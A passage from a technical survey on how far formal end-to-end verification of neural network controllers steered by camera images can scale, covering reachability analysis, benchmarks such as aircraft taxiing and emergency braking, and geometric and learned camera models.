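# How far end-to-end verification of camera-driven control systems scales

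## What is proved when a camera is in the control loop

End-to-end verification of a camera-driven control system is an attempt to prove, by calculation, that a vehicle or robot stays safe while a neural network steers it from camera images. "End-to-end" means that the proof covers the whole chain: where the vehicle is, what image its camera takes there, what command the network computes from that image, and where that command takes the vehicle. In ordinary testing, an engineer picks one starting point, simulates the drive and checks how it ends. A proof has to cover every starting point in some range. Because there are infinitely many, each step of the calculation works on whole sets of positions and speeds at once.

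Verification tools have existed for some years for controllers that get position and speed directly, as a handful of numbers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) names three of them, Verisig, ReachNN and POLAR, and points out that none applies directly when the controller's input is a camera image. Images are large, so the calculation takes a lot of computing and its results are imprecise. A more basic problem is that nobody has a formula for the image the camera will produce.

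### The loop, and the part of it without a formula

The state of a system is the short list of numbers that fixes its physical situation, for example the distance to an obstacle and the speed. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as

$$x_{k+1} = D\big(x_k,\; C(P(x_k, e_k))\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, and $e_k$ is everything else that affects the image, such as the weather or the look of the car in front. The camera $P$ turns both into an image, and the controller $C$ turns the image into an action. The controller contains the perception network, which estimates a quantity like distance or, in some systems, outputs the action directly. The dynamics $D$ give the next state from the current state and the action, and the next image depends on that state.

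Because of this feedback, checking the network alone proves little about the whole system. An error of half a metre in one distance estimate may do no harm if the next few estimates are good, but it may also move the vehicle to a place where the estimates get worse.

$D$ is usually a line or two of physics. $C$ is long but explicit. It consists of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions, all of which a computer can bound. $P$ has no such description. Cai and colleagues give the example of requiring the network to recognise all images with a car five metres ahead. To check this, someone would first have to define the set of all such images, covering every car, lighting condition and background. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) notes that for an aircraft on a runway, this would mean defining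 all the arrangements of pixels that look like a runway.

So the proof uses a camera model in place of the camera: a function $\hat P$ from the state to an image, either derived from geometry or learned, in which case it is itself a neural network trained on pairs of states and images. Most learned camera models also take latent variables $z$, extra inputs that stand for whatever changes the picture while the state stays fixed. The loop becomes

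$$x_{k+1} = D\big(x_k,\; C(\hat P(x_k, z_k))\big)$$

and every part of it is now explicit. The change also shrinks the input. Katz and colleagues joined their camera model to their perception network and got a single network with four inputs, two for the state and two latent, where the perception network alone had 128 pixels as inputs. The image is still there, but only as a layer in the middle.

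### Sets of states, and why they swell

The reachable set $R_k$ contains every state the system can be in at step $k$, given a set of starting states $R_0$ and any allowed values of $z$ at each step. The system is safe up to step $k$ if none of the sets $R_0, \dots, R_k$ overlaps the unsafe region. Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so a verifier computes an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and usually other states as well. If this larger set avoids the unsafe region, so does the true set. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may include unsafe states the vehicle can reach or consist entirely of states it can't.

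A method is sound if everything it reports as safe is safe in the system it models. Soundness alone is a weak property, since a program that always returns "don't know" is sound. It is harder to make a sound method tight enough to prove something.

A proof that is sound for the camera model covers every image the model can produce from the states and latent values in question, and no others. It establishes safety in the real world only if the real camera never delivers an image outside that set that would change the outcome. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that they have no formal guarantee of this for their own system.

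The standard way to over-approximate a neural network's possible outputs is bound propagation. Take a unit that computes $\max(0, 2a - b)$, where $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1. Then $2a - b$ lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. Those limits become the input limits of the next layer, and so on to the end of the network. Plain intervals like these need the least computation. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) lists methods that need more computation but keep more information about how a quantity depends on the inputs, because they carry straight-line limits, many-sided shapes or polynomials through the layers.

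The choice of bounding method makes a large difference in practice. Geng and colleagues bounded the safety margin of a camera-controlled cart balancing a pole over 20 steps. With plain intervals, the range of possible margins was 0.695 wide on average, and the computation took 0.07 seconds per box of starting states. A version with linear bounds narrowed the range to 0.013 and took 0.81 seconds. A more thorough linear method narrowed it to 0.010 but took 53 seconds.

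Plain intervals mainly lose information about how variables depend on each other. In a toy system, suppose the state $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and the camera is perfect, so the image is just $x$. The controller outputs the action $-x$, and the next state is the old state plus the action. The next state is then $x - x = 0$ for every $x$.

If the state and action are instead tracked as separate intervals, the state lies in $[0, 1]$ and the action in $[-1, 0]$, so their computed sum can be anywhere in $[-1, 1]$. This calculation allows pairs that never occur, such as state 1 with action 0, because it ignores the action's dependence on the state. The true set is a single point, but the computed set is twice as wide as the initial one. The next two steps give $[-2, 2]$ and $[-4, 4]$, so a controller that brings the system to its target in one step appears to let it drift without limit.

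*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) uses a well-known and slightly simpler form of the example, $x - x$ on the same interval. For whole control loops, *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) makes the corresponding point that treating the system and its controller too separately can hide the stability the controller provides.

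Most verifiers combine two remedies. The first is to keep track of the dependency. If the verifier carries the equation "action $= -x$" through the calculation instead of the interval $[-1, 0]$, the terms cancel and the answer is exactly 0. The result is exact only because everything in this example is linear. Real networks are nonlinear, and linear bounds on a nonlinear function always leave some slack.

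The other fix is to split the starting set into cells, small boxes that the verifier checks separately. With two cells, $[0, \tfrac12]$ and $[\tfrac12, 1]$, the same naive interval calculation gives $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ for each. With $n$ equal cells it gives $[-\tfrac1n, \tfrac1n]$. Splitting preserves soundness because, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) explains, the union of the cells' results is still a valid over-approximation for the whole starting set. However, it takes more computing time, which grows quickly when the state has more than one dimension.

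The first proof for an aircraft steered from images lost this dependency. To bound the aircraft's heading after a step, Katz and colleagues added the turn produced by the largest steering angle in the cell to the largest heading in the cell. But the controller steers against the heading error, so those two extremes do not normally occur together. The cells were small enough to keep the overestimate tolerable. Cai and colleagues call slack that arises within one control period (the time between two successive control actions) one-step error. They distinguish it from multi-step error, which arises when the verifier re-encloses the set between periods.

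A cell is verified if the over-approximation stays clear of the unsafe region, falsified if a simulated run starting in the cell becomes unsafe, and unresolved if neither happens. A falsified cell may still contain many safe states, but Akinwande and colleagues conservatively mark the whole cell unsafe. The earlier taxiing study has no separate category for falsified cells. Red cells in its map of the state space are those where the analysis was inconclusive, except for the strips beyond the runway edge, which count as failures from the start.

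### The taxiing benchmark

Two small systems recur through this literature. The older one comes from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. A Cessna 208B in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 rolls along a runway at 5 m/s, and a camera on its right wing takes one image per second. The state has two numbers, the sideways position $p$ relative to the centreline and the heading error $\theta$. In the form that Katz and colleagues verified, the motion is

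$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi_k$$

with speed $v = 5$ m/s and a distance $L = 5$ m between the front and back wheels. The perception network estimates both state variables from the image, and the steering angle is $\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$, where the hats mark the estimates. If one reads the angles in degrees, an aircraft 10 m off the centreline and pointing straight ahead gets a steering angle of 7.4°. The motion advances in steps of $\Delta t = 0.05$ s but the steering updates at 1 Hz, so each angle stays in force for 20 steps.

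The original image is 200×360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers. Julian and colleagues cropped out the sky and the nose of the aircraft, converted the rest to a 128×256 grayscale image, divided that into 128 squares, and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each square. They then shifted the values so that the mean brightness was 0.5. The network receives the resulting 8×16 grayscale image, or 128 numbers. It has only 32 ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Julian and colleagues wanted as few units as possible without losing accuracy, partly so that verification tools could check the network faster. They had therefore already simplified the benchmark to suit the tools before anyone tried to prove the closed loop safe.

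They did not attempt that proof, but searched for small pixel disturbances that would push the aircraft more than 10 m from the centre. In one series of searches, disturbances of up to 0.028 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, led to a failure after 26 steps. The search at 0.027 found no failure, but a search like this cannot rule one out.

Katz and colleagues set the two conditions that later work has kept. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline, the distance to the edge of the runway, and the controller must guide it towards the middle. For the second condition, the aircraft can start anywhere within 10 m of the centreline with a heading error of at most 10°. The grid covers ±11 m and ±30° in 128×128 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree.

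### The braking benchmark

The second system is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and must brake in time. Cai and colleagues introduced it to this line of work because its networks are much closer to modern ones. The state is the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - (a_0 + a_1 u_k)\,\Delta t$$

The braking command $u_k$ lies between 0 and 1. Akinwande and colleagues took the constants from the published model: $a_0 = 2.53$ m/s², the deceleration without braking, and $a_1 = 5.40$ m/s² for the brakes. Control runs at 20 Hz, so here the control period and the motion step are both 0.05 s. The driving simulator CARLA produces the 32×32-pixel images, in grayscale (1,024 numbers) or colour (3,072 numbers, 24 times as many as in the taxiing image). The perception network estimates only the distance. A second network computes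 the braking command from this estimate and the true speed, so the proof assumes that the car's speed is measured exactly.

The car is safe if its speed reaches zero before the distance does. The starting set covers distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, divided into a 100×100 grid of cells that each span 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

Full braking in this benchmark gives 7.93 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. By simple arithmetic, nearly a third of the grid's area lies inside the stopping distance, where no controller could stop the car in time. Akinwande and colleagues falsified 3,464 of the 10,000 cells with the grayscale camera model, and most of these failures must be due to the limits of braking rather than errors in the network's perception.

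### Five measures of scale

Claims that verification "scales" can refer to at least five different quantities.

Image resolution here means the number of pixels times the number of colour channels in the image used in the proof. It can differ from the camera's own resolution, as it does in the taxiing benchmark. A proof over 32×32 images covers only the images that the camera model can produce from a few state and latent inputs. More pixels make the middle of the network wider and the bounds looser, but they do not add dimensions to the starting set.

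Network size, whether measured in parameters, layers or nonlinear units, has to include the camera model, because the verifier has to propagate bounds through it too. In the taxiing study, the perception network has 32 ReLU units and the camera model in front of it has 1,024, in four layers of 256.

State dimension, the number of variables in the state, matters so much because the number of cells grows exponentially with it. At 128 cells per variable, two variables make 16,384 cells and four make about 268 million.

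The time horizon is the length of operation that the proof covers, and comparisons between horizons depend on the unit. Akinwande and colleagues list a window of 16 seconds for taxiing and 11.9 seconds for braking. The taxiing window contains 320 motion steps but only 16 control actions, while the braking window contains 238 of each, so the braking controller processes about fifteen times as many images. The braking window covers every possible run to its end, because a car at 30 m/s comes to rest within 11.9 seconds even with no braking. Taxiing has no natural end, but a proof can still cover all later time if the computed set stops changing from one step to the next, which Katz and colleagues found happened after 16 seconds.

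Studies usually measure the computing time for the whole proof in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour of computation on one graphics processor. Processors differ a lot, so comparisons between studies are rough. The computing time also means little unless the study reports the share of cells that the proof resolved.

A record on one of these measures is hard to interpret without the other four, because a verifier can nearly always improve one by doing worse on another. For example, a larger image loosens the bounds. This is tolerable over a few steps, but over many steps the verifier needs smaller cells to compensate. Smaller cells take more machine time, and the increase grows with the number of state variables.

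The systems that Geng and colleagues verified use 96×96 grayscale images, which have nine times as many pixels as the grayscale braking images, and two of the systems have four state variables instead of two. But their horizon is only 20 steps, which is 2 seconds for their version of the braking car and 0.4 seconds for the cart with the pole. The braking car starts between 6 and 8 m from the obstacle at 6 to 6.4 m/s, a small part of the range in the standard benchmark. Two of its four state variables are the strength of the brakes and the basic deceleration, which stay constant during a run and do not appear in the image. With a time limit of 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, 55.55% of the braking car's starting set stayed unresolved, as did 8.18% of the set for the cart with the pole. Akinwande and colleagues used 1,043 GPU-hours to resolve every cell of the full grayscale braking grid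 over 238 steps, with two state variables and 32×32 images.

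## Image resolution and geometric camera models

In the taxiing benchmark, the camera captures 216,000 numbers per image, the perception network takes 128 as input, and the image in the proof depends on only four variables. Any of these figures could be called the system's "resolution" or "input size", but they affect a proof in quite different ways.

### Three numbers behind one word

The number of pixels the camera captures matters least, because the verifier only has to handle the image the network receives. Preprocessing usually crops, averages or converts the picture before it reaches the network, and the camera model has to reproduce that step. In the taxiing proof, the learned camera model outputs the 8×16 image directly, so it replaces the cropping and averaging as well as the camera.

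The verifier must bound more quantities before the first layer when the network reads more pixels, and it must split more dimensions into cells when the image depends on more independent variables.

The resolution of a paper's illustrations is easy to confuse with the size of the images the network reads, or with the number of variables that change those images. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) illustrates most of its test scenes with pictures from a 1920×1080 camera. The network in the drone it verifies reads 49×49 colour images, or 7,203 numbers, and only the drone's position, which has three coordinates, changes the image.

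The variables behind an image matter because they constrain how its pixels can change together. A 100×100 colour image has 30,000 input values, but if it shows two jointed arms on a plain background, two angles could determine all of them. Much of the work on verifying neural networks lets each pixel vary independently within a small range. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that this fails for movement. A slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, and ranges wide enough to cover those changes would be too wide to prove anything.

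A row of ten pixels shows the difference. One pixel is white (1), the other nine are black (0), and the white one can be in any position, so there are ten possible images. If each pixel can instead take any value from 0 to 1 independently, the set contains 1,024 black-and-white images, including an all-white one, and infinitely many grey ones. A unit in the network that adds up the row outputs exactly 1 on each of the ten possible images, but its computed range is 0 to 10.

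Splitting also works much better with few variables. Cutting the ranges of two angles into 100 pieces each gives 10,000 cells, while halving the range of each of 30,000 free pixels would give $2^{30000}$. If two angles determine all 30,000 pixels, the problem has only two input variables, and the pixels are intermediate values.

### Moving the parts of a picture

Estornell and colleagues built their method around this structure. They tested it on three simulated systems from Gym, a standard collection of control tasks: Pendulum (one swinging arm), CartPole (a cart balancing a pole) and Acrobot (two linked arms). Someone has to split the scene into objects once for each environment. Each object gets a cut-out picture, a mask marking which pixels it covers, and a rule for how it moves when the state changes. In Acrobot, the first arm's cut-out rotates by its angle $\theta_1$. The second arm's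 cut-out rotates by $\theta_2$ and also shifts to the end of the first arm. The other two of Acrobot's four state variables are speeds, which don't show in a still picture.

The calculation for one control period starts from a range of states, say $\theta_1$ between 45° and 50° and $\theta_2$ between 10° and 13°. The verifier converts this to ranges for the movements $\mu$ of each object. For each pixel of each moving cut-out it then finds two linear functions that enclose the pixel's value $p$ over the whole range:

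$$w^{\ell}\mu + b^{\ell} \;\le\; p(\mu) \;\le\; w^{u}\mu + b^{u}$$

An older tool, DeepG, fits the functions that bound the pixel values. It fits them to samples from the range of movements, then corrects them until they hold over the whole range. The mask needs bounds too, since the object covers different pixels as it moves. Because the bounds are functions of $\mu$ rather than fixed numbers, they keep two pixels that brighten together linked, unlike the independent ranges in the ten-pixel row.

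Next the verifier puts the picture back together. If $Y_0$ is the background, $Y_i$ the moved cut-out of object $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its moved mask (1 where the object covers the pixel, 0 elsewhere), then the value of a pixel is

$$Y = Y_0\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_i) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,Y_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{n}(1-\alpha_j)$$

With one object, this is $(1-\alpha_1)Y_0 + \alpha_1 Y_1$, which shows the object where it is present and the background everywhere else. With several objects, later ones hide earlier ones. The products are nonlinear, so the verifier bounds them with CROWN, which propagates linear bounds. Estornell and colleagues modified CROWN to start from the bounds DeepG had already found. They say that running CROWN directly on the rotations and shifts can take an unmanageable amount of memory and give useless bounds.

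The same modified CROWN then propagates the pixel limits through the controller, a fully connected network with six layers, to get a range of actions. The last step applies the equations of motion to the ranges of states and actions and encloses the result in a box, which is the set of starting states for the next control period. As published, the algorithm treats the two ranges separately in this step. That would lose the link between state and action and introduce the kind of slack seen with the toy controller with output $-x$.

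The times below are in seconds on a desktop with an Nvidia 4090 graphics card. Estornell and colleagues measured the values in the first four columns, and those in the last are calculated by division.

| System | 10×10 | 25×25 | 50×50 | 100×100 | Growth from 25×25 to 100×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 4.32 | 12 times |
| CartPole | 2.48 | 4.83 | 5.96 | 17.28 | 3.6 times |
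| Acrobot | 2.34 | 4.92 | 6.03 | 26.20 | 5.3 times |

The largest images have 16 times as many pixels as the 25×25 ones, so the time grew more slowly than the pixel count in all three systems. I would be cautious about extrapolating from this, because most of the slower-than-proportional growth occurred at the smaller image sizes.

Increasing the image size from 50×50 to 100×100 quadrupled the number of pixels and multiplied the verification time by 3.8 for Pendulum, 2.9 for CartPole and 4.3 for Acrobot, which is close to proportional. If Acrobot's time kept growing in proportion to the number of pixels, a 1920×1080 image would take about an hour and a half per control period.

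These times are also only for bounding the image and leave out the controller and the dynamics. DeepG takes longer on wider ranges of states, and the box of states usually grows over several periods, so the image bounds then take longer to compute.

Looseness grew with resolution too. Estornell and colleagues measured it as the gap between each computed limit and the nearest state in a set of simulated runs, summed over the state variables. The gap widened with every step, and on Acrobot it widened fastest for 100×100 images. Each resolution had a separately trained controller, so it is hard to tell how much of this the resolution itself caused. Estornell and colleagues mention two possible explanations: larger images may be harder to bound, or the controller trained on them may steer more erratically. A fairer test would put one fixed controller behind a layer that shrinks every image to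 the same size.

The experiments show that sound reachable sets can be computed for 30,000-input controllers over several steps. They did not include an unsafe region to check the sets against, so there is no count of verified cells to compare with the braking benchmark.

### Rendering a whole scene

Cut-outs suit flat pictures of arms and carts. For a vehicle driving through a three-dimensional place, Habeeb and colleagues started from the way computer graphics draws one. The scene is a list of coloured triangles, and a simple camera formula gives the pixel in which each corner lands. For a camera at $(x_p, y_p, z_p)$ with focal length $l$ and pixel width $p_w$, a corner at $(x_0, y_0, z_0)$ lands in pixel column

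$$a = \left\lfloor \frac{l\,(x_0 - x_p)}{p_w\,(z_p - z_0)} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so the camera can move a little without changing $a$. The image stays the same as long as no corner crosses into another pixel or enters or leaves the field of view. The positions that give one image therefore form a region with flat sides, which the verifier can describe with linear inequalities.

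The network gets the same input and gives the same output everywhere in such a region. The verifier runs the network once, moves the whole region according to that output, splits the result into new regions and repeats. It needs no bound propagation, and the network could be of any size or type.

The difficulty is the number of regions. In the drone's 49-pixel-wide image, a corner 10 m away moves by one pixel when the camera shifts about 15 cm sideways. At 1,920 pixels across, the formula gives a shift of about 4 mm, so each corner in the scene would cut the space about 39 times as finely in that direction. Higher resolution therefore multiplies the number of cases here, whereas it affects bound propagation through width and slack.

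Even with 49×49 images, the method soon reached its limit as the number of edges in the scene grew. The network had three convolutional and two fully connected layers and chose whether the drone went left, straight or right. The drone started anywhere in a cube 1 cm wide and had to reach a plane 9.5 m ahead without hitting anything. A version that groups regions with the same network output proved a scene with 36 edges safe in about three minutes and one with 636 edges in 28 minutes. With 786 edges, the solver ran out of time while listing the images visible from one of the 1 cm cubes. The proof succeeded only for a quarter of that cube, and took 16 minutes.

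*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2024), a follow-up by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, replaces exact images with interval images. An interval image stores a minimum and maximum red, green and blue value for each pixel, and these ranges include every image the camera could take from a given region. For each triangle in the scene, the verifier computes which pixels it may cover and how far away it may be. If a red triangle certainly covers a pixel at a distance of 10 to 10.5 m, a green triangle at 20 m or more cannot be visible there, so the pixel stays red. A pixel near the red triangle's border might be red, green or background, so its range has to include all three.

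A standard network verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, then determines which of the three directions the network could output for any image within those ranges. If more than one is possible, the search branches. When a branch leads to a collision with an obstacle, the verifier traces the collision back to the region it came from and subdivides that region. As a last resort, it uses regions of identical images.

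This made far larger scenes possible with the same 49×49 images and similarly small networks. The largest, a piece of London built from OpenStreetMap data, had 95,850 edges and took 76 hours on a desktop processor. For a scene with 5,187 edges, the newer method, which uses interval images, finished in 48 minutes, while the older method, which computes exact regions, had found only 22 regions after more than nine hours. Neither method was consistently faster on small scenes. A scene with 39 edges took 126 seconds with exact regions and over three hours with interval images. When the target plane was 25.5 m away instead of 6.5 or 10.5 m, five runs on the larger scenes had not reached a verdict after 20 hours.

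The London results look weaker once we consider how many possible moves the interval images ruled out, which Habeeb and colleagues list for each scene. In the simplest scene, the images ruled out 24 of 36 moves, leaving only one direction at each step. In the two London scenes, the search trees had 403 and 397 nodes with three possible moves each, and the images ruled out no moves in one scene and five in the other. Nearly every direction remained possible at nearly every node, and the vehicle was safe because none of those routes hit anything. The proof would therefore hold for almost any network with the same three outputs. Handling 95,850 edges is an achievement in rendering, but it is poor evidence that the method can verify what a network does with such detailed images.

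### Camera geometry as network layers

A third approach is to write the camera formula as a neural network, so that existing verification tools can handle the camera and controller together. Santa Cruz and Shoukry did this in 2022 with NNLander-VeriF, which checks aircraft that land by camera. As Habeeb and colleagues describe it, the method divides the state space into cells and represents the runway as a simple geometric shape, with only black and white pixels. It can prove that a cell is safe, but not that a cell is unsafe.

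The idea has since developed into the geometric generative model described in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026). The model draws a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings, from any camera position and angle, which together are given by six variables. Its weights come from the camera's focal length and image size and the corners of the object, so it needs no training.

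To decide whether a pixel lies inside a polygon, the model computes one number $a_i$ for each edge, whose sign tells on which side of the edge the pixel lies. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which is the case exactly when

$$\sum_i |a_i| - \Big|\sum_i a_i\Big| = 0$$

Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU units, since $|a| = \max(a,0) + \max(-a,0)$, but the network becomes large because every pixel needs its own copy of the test for every edge. At 640×480, the largest layer has 6.1 million units for a sign with 9 corners and 47.3 million for runway markings with 76 corners. The learned camera model in the taxiing proof had 1,024 units in total, although for a much smaller image.

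Santa Cruz and colleagues ran their model at up to 1920×1440 pixels. At that resolution, it took 114 milliseconds to draw a single image of the runway markings and 13 milliseconds to draw one of the sign. For their certificates, they tested the position-estimating network on a grid of 1.58 million camera poses for the sign and 5.83 million for the runway, rather than bounding all the images from a range of positions. They then added a margin for the gaps between grid points, based on how fast the image and the network's output can change. The network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers and reads 640×480 black-and-white images. Each image has 307,200 pixels, ten times the number of inputs in the largest images of Estornell and colleagues.

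The resulting guarantees are loose. For the sign, seen from 0.35 to 1.5 m away, the certified position error is 43 cm. For a scaled-down runway 30 cm long, seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, it is 2.03 m. Most of each error is the network's worst error on the grid (1.96 m for the runway), so tighter verification would help very little. The margin added to it also assumes a limit of 1 on how fast the drawn image changes with the camera's pose, which may not hold because a black-and-white image changes in jumps of whole pixels. The certificate covers only the position estimate, and no vehicle acts on that estimate, so this is not yet an end-to-end proof.

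Higher resolution also increased the pixel error between the drawn images and real ones. The corners of the sign were up to about 3 pixels off at 640×480, but less than one pixel off at low resolution. The same physical error in the camera model covers more pixels in a higher-resolution image, and the guarantee holds only while the number of wrong pixels stays within a set limit.

### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

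All the scenes so far consist of polygons that someone drew. Gaussian splatting, a technique from computer graphics, builds a scene from photographs, as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) computes upper and lower limits for every pixel when the camera moves or turns within a given range. One example is a toy bulldozer seen by a camera that shifts 10 cm sideways.

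Most steps of the drawing process are smooth, and linear bounds work well on them, but they work poorly on sorting the blobs by distance. If the camera's position is uncertain, any of several blobs might be in front, and counting each of them as the front one adds up their colours until the upper bound is white. Li and colleagues replaced the sorting with a separate comparison for each pair of blobs, which limits how much each blob can contribute. They also needed a new way to bound matrix inverses, which become unstable for very thin blobs.

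Their program handled scenes with over 750,000 blobs and ran 2 to 14 times faster than the earlier interval method for triangle scenes, with comparable precision. It also allows the camera to rotate, which the triangle method does not. But it only outputs bounds on an image, so end-to-end verification would still have to cover the controller and the vehicle. The London scenes are a reason for caution, since a verifier can bound a very detailed image and still prove almost nothing about how the network will respond to it.

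### What these scenes leave out

Each method has different limits. A cut-out that rotates, shifts or changes size cannot show a previously hidden side of an object, such as one that appears when a car drives past a parked van. The method of Estornell and colleagues needs a scene that divides cleanly into objects, and they consider it best suited to simulators. The drone and the warehouse robot of Habeeb and colleagues keep their cameras pointing in one direction, and nothing else in the scene moves. The geometric generative model draws one flat object that must be fully in view. Santa Cruz and colleagues extended their method to cluttered images, but it works only if the clutter adds few enough pixels near the target.

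The existing formulas could accommodate some variation in appearance. Estornell and colleagues use image transformations with terms for brightness and contrast, though their experiments only move objects. Li and colleagues let the scene itself vary within linear limits. But someone has to specify each change in advance as a formula with a few variables, which is feasible for a uniformly darker picture and much harder for rain, glare, a dirty lens or every car that might be standing in the road.

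The proofs are exact for their synthetic scenes, but how well they apply to a real road has to be measured. Habeeb and colleagues cite a study by Fremont and others that repeated simulated drives on a real test track. Of the runs that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. For variation that can't be described geometrically, the alternative is to learn the camera model from images.

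## Learned camera models and the range of images they cover

A learned camera model removes the need to write down the geometry of the scene, but someone still has to choose the conditions for taking the training pictures and the range of the latent variables. These two choices determine which images the proof covers.

### A small copy of a large image generator

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 pictures from the X-Plane simulator, all of the same 200-metre stretch of one runway, with sideways positions spread evenly over ±11 m and headings over ±30°. Two pictures with the same sideways position and heading can still differ, because the aircraft may be next to a dash of the centreline in one and a gap in the other. The two latent variables, each between −1 and 1, were meant to account for such differences.

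The camera model began as a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained together. The generator turns a state and latent values into an image. The discriminator receives an image and its state, and estimates the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between making these estimates more accurate and changing the generator to make them less accurate. Because the discriminator receives the state, it learns to reject a realistic runway image if the runway's angle doesn't match that state.

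The resulting generator made good images, but it had convolutional layers and, by the count of Akinwande and colleagues, 2.76 million parameters. Most verification tools at the time accepted only plain, fully connected networks with ReLU units or similar. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a plain network $g$ to copy the large generator $G$, a step called distillation. They minimised the average of

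$$\|G(z,s)-g(z,s)\|_1-\lambda\,D(g(z,s),s)$$

over random states $s$ and latent values $z$. The first term adds up the differences between the two images, pixel by pixel. The second lowers the total when the discriminator $D$ rates the copy's image as real, with a small weight $\lambda$ of 0.007. The copy has 232,000 parameters, about a twelfth as many as the original.

They also trained a plain network directly against the discriminator, without copying anything. That network seemed to produce only views from between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on it could have been sound for the model without covering an aircraft passing a dash.

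The copy and the perception network together formed a single network with only four inputs, few enough for the verifier to split them all. In each cell, it kept dividing the ranges of the two state variables and the two latents until it had computed the smallest and largest steering angles to within 0.0001. The first results showed that latent values near the ends of their range often gave images with odd artefacts, so Katz and colleagues narrowed the range to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the latent square. By their own measure, this hardly reduced the variety of images, but the choice relied on a judgement about which images count as realistic, and the proof doesn't cover anything outside the narrower range.

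Their measure of coverage takes each real picture $o_i$, with its state $s_i$, and finds the closest image the camera model can produce for that state:

$$\min_{z}\;\|g(z,s_i)-o_i\|_2$$

The model's recall is the share of real pictures with a distance below some limit. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has switched from white to black, or that each of the 128 pixels is off by about 0.09. In the distilled model's worst match in the training set, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off.

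Small errors in the image model can matter. Akinwande and colleagues later measured a typical error of 0.041 per pixel for the distilled model with its latents at zero, which is larger than the 0.028 at which Julian and colleagues found a failure. However, Julian and colleagues searched for disturbances that did harm, and modelling errors aren't selected that way. Katz and colleagues also got similar paths from nine starting positions whether they simulated with real or generated images. Still, the proof doesn't cover a real image that differs from the model's by this much.

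### Latent regions labelled by steering command

Training determines what each latent in a GAN changes in the picture, and that change may not be something a person could name. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to attach meanings to latents afterwards. They trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each picture into a few numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from them. Their pictures were 80×64 grayscale images from a car driving around a track in CARLA, and the encoder reduced the 5,120 pixels in each to eight latent variables.

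The simulator also recorded the steering command for each picture, so each picture's point in the eight-dimensional latent space had a command. To define the region for left turns, Parameshwaran and Wang took the points with negative commands, left out those more than two standard deviations from the mean, and formed the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the rest. A verifier then checked the decoder and controller together. The steering command had to be zero or negative at every point in the left-turn region.

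Nearly all of these checks took less than a second, while similar checks in which the pixels varied independently took three to five seconds. The controllers were NvidiaNet, a driving network, and ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. Both met all five requirements on clean pictures. Once the autoencoder was retrained with pictures at 80% to 120% of normal brightness, NvidiaNet no longer kept its command between 0.1 and 0.4 throughout the region for moderate turns in the positive direction. ResNet18 met every requirement up to a range of 60% to 140% and failed two of the five at 50% to 150%.

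These results are useful for single commands, but they don't extend to a whole drive. The eight latents describe everything in the picture at once, including the car's place on the road, and no equation connects them to position or speed. The verifier therefore can't work out which images follow a given command. Parameshwaran and Wang leave closed-loop analysis to future work. The regions are also less certain than the calculation done on them. Parameshwaran and Wang claim that every point between left-turn pictures decodes to another left-turn picture, but they give little support for it. If the hull contained a right-hand bend, the requirement would be wrong there, and a controller that passed would give the wrong command.

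### One picture for every state

A simpler way to handle latents that have no meaning is to remove them. *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a decoder whose only input is the physical state, so each state gives exactly one image. The paper dates from December 2025 and has had several revisions and titles, including *Action-Guided Reachability*.

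The decoder first expands two state variables through fully connected layers to a coarse grid of 12×12 points. Three further layers double the resolution each time, up to 96×96 pixels. Adding up the published layer sizes gives about 31,000 parameters, far fewer than in the distilled taxiing generator, although the image has 72 times as many pixels. For each benchmark in the first version, Geng and colleagues trained the decoder on 10,000 pairs of states and pictures, without a discriminator. They minimised

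$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(\hat I_{ij}-I_{ij})^2+\lambda\,\|C(\hat I)-C(I)\|_2^2$$

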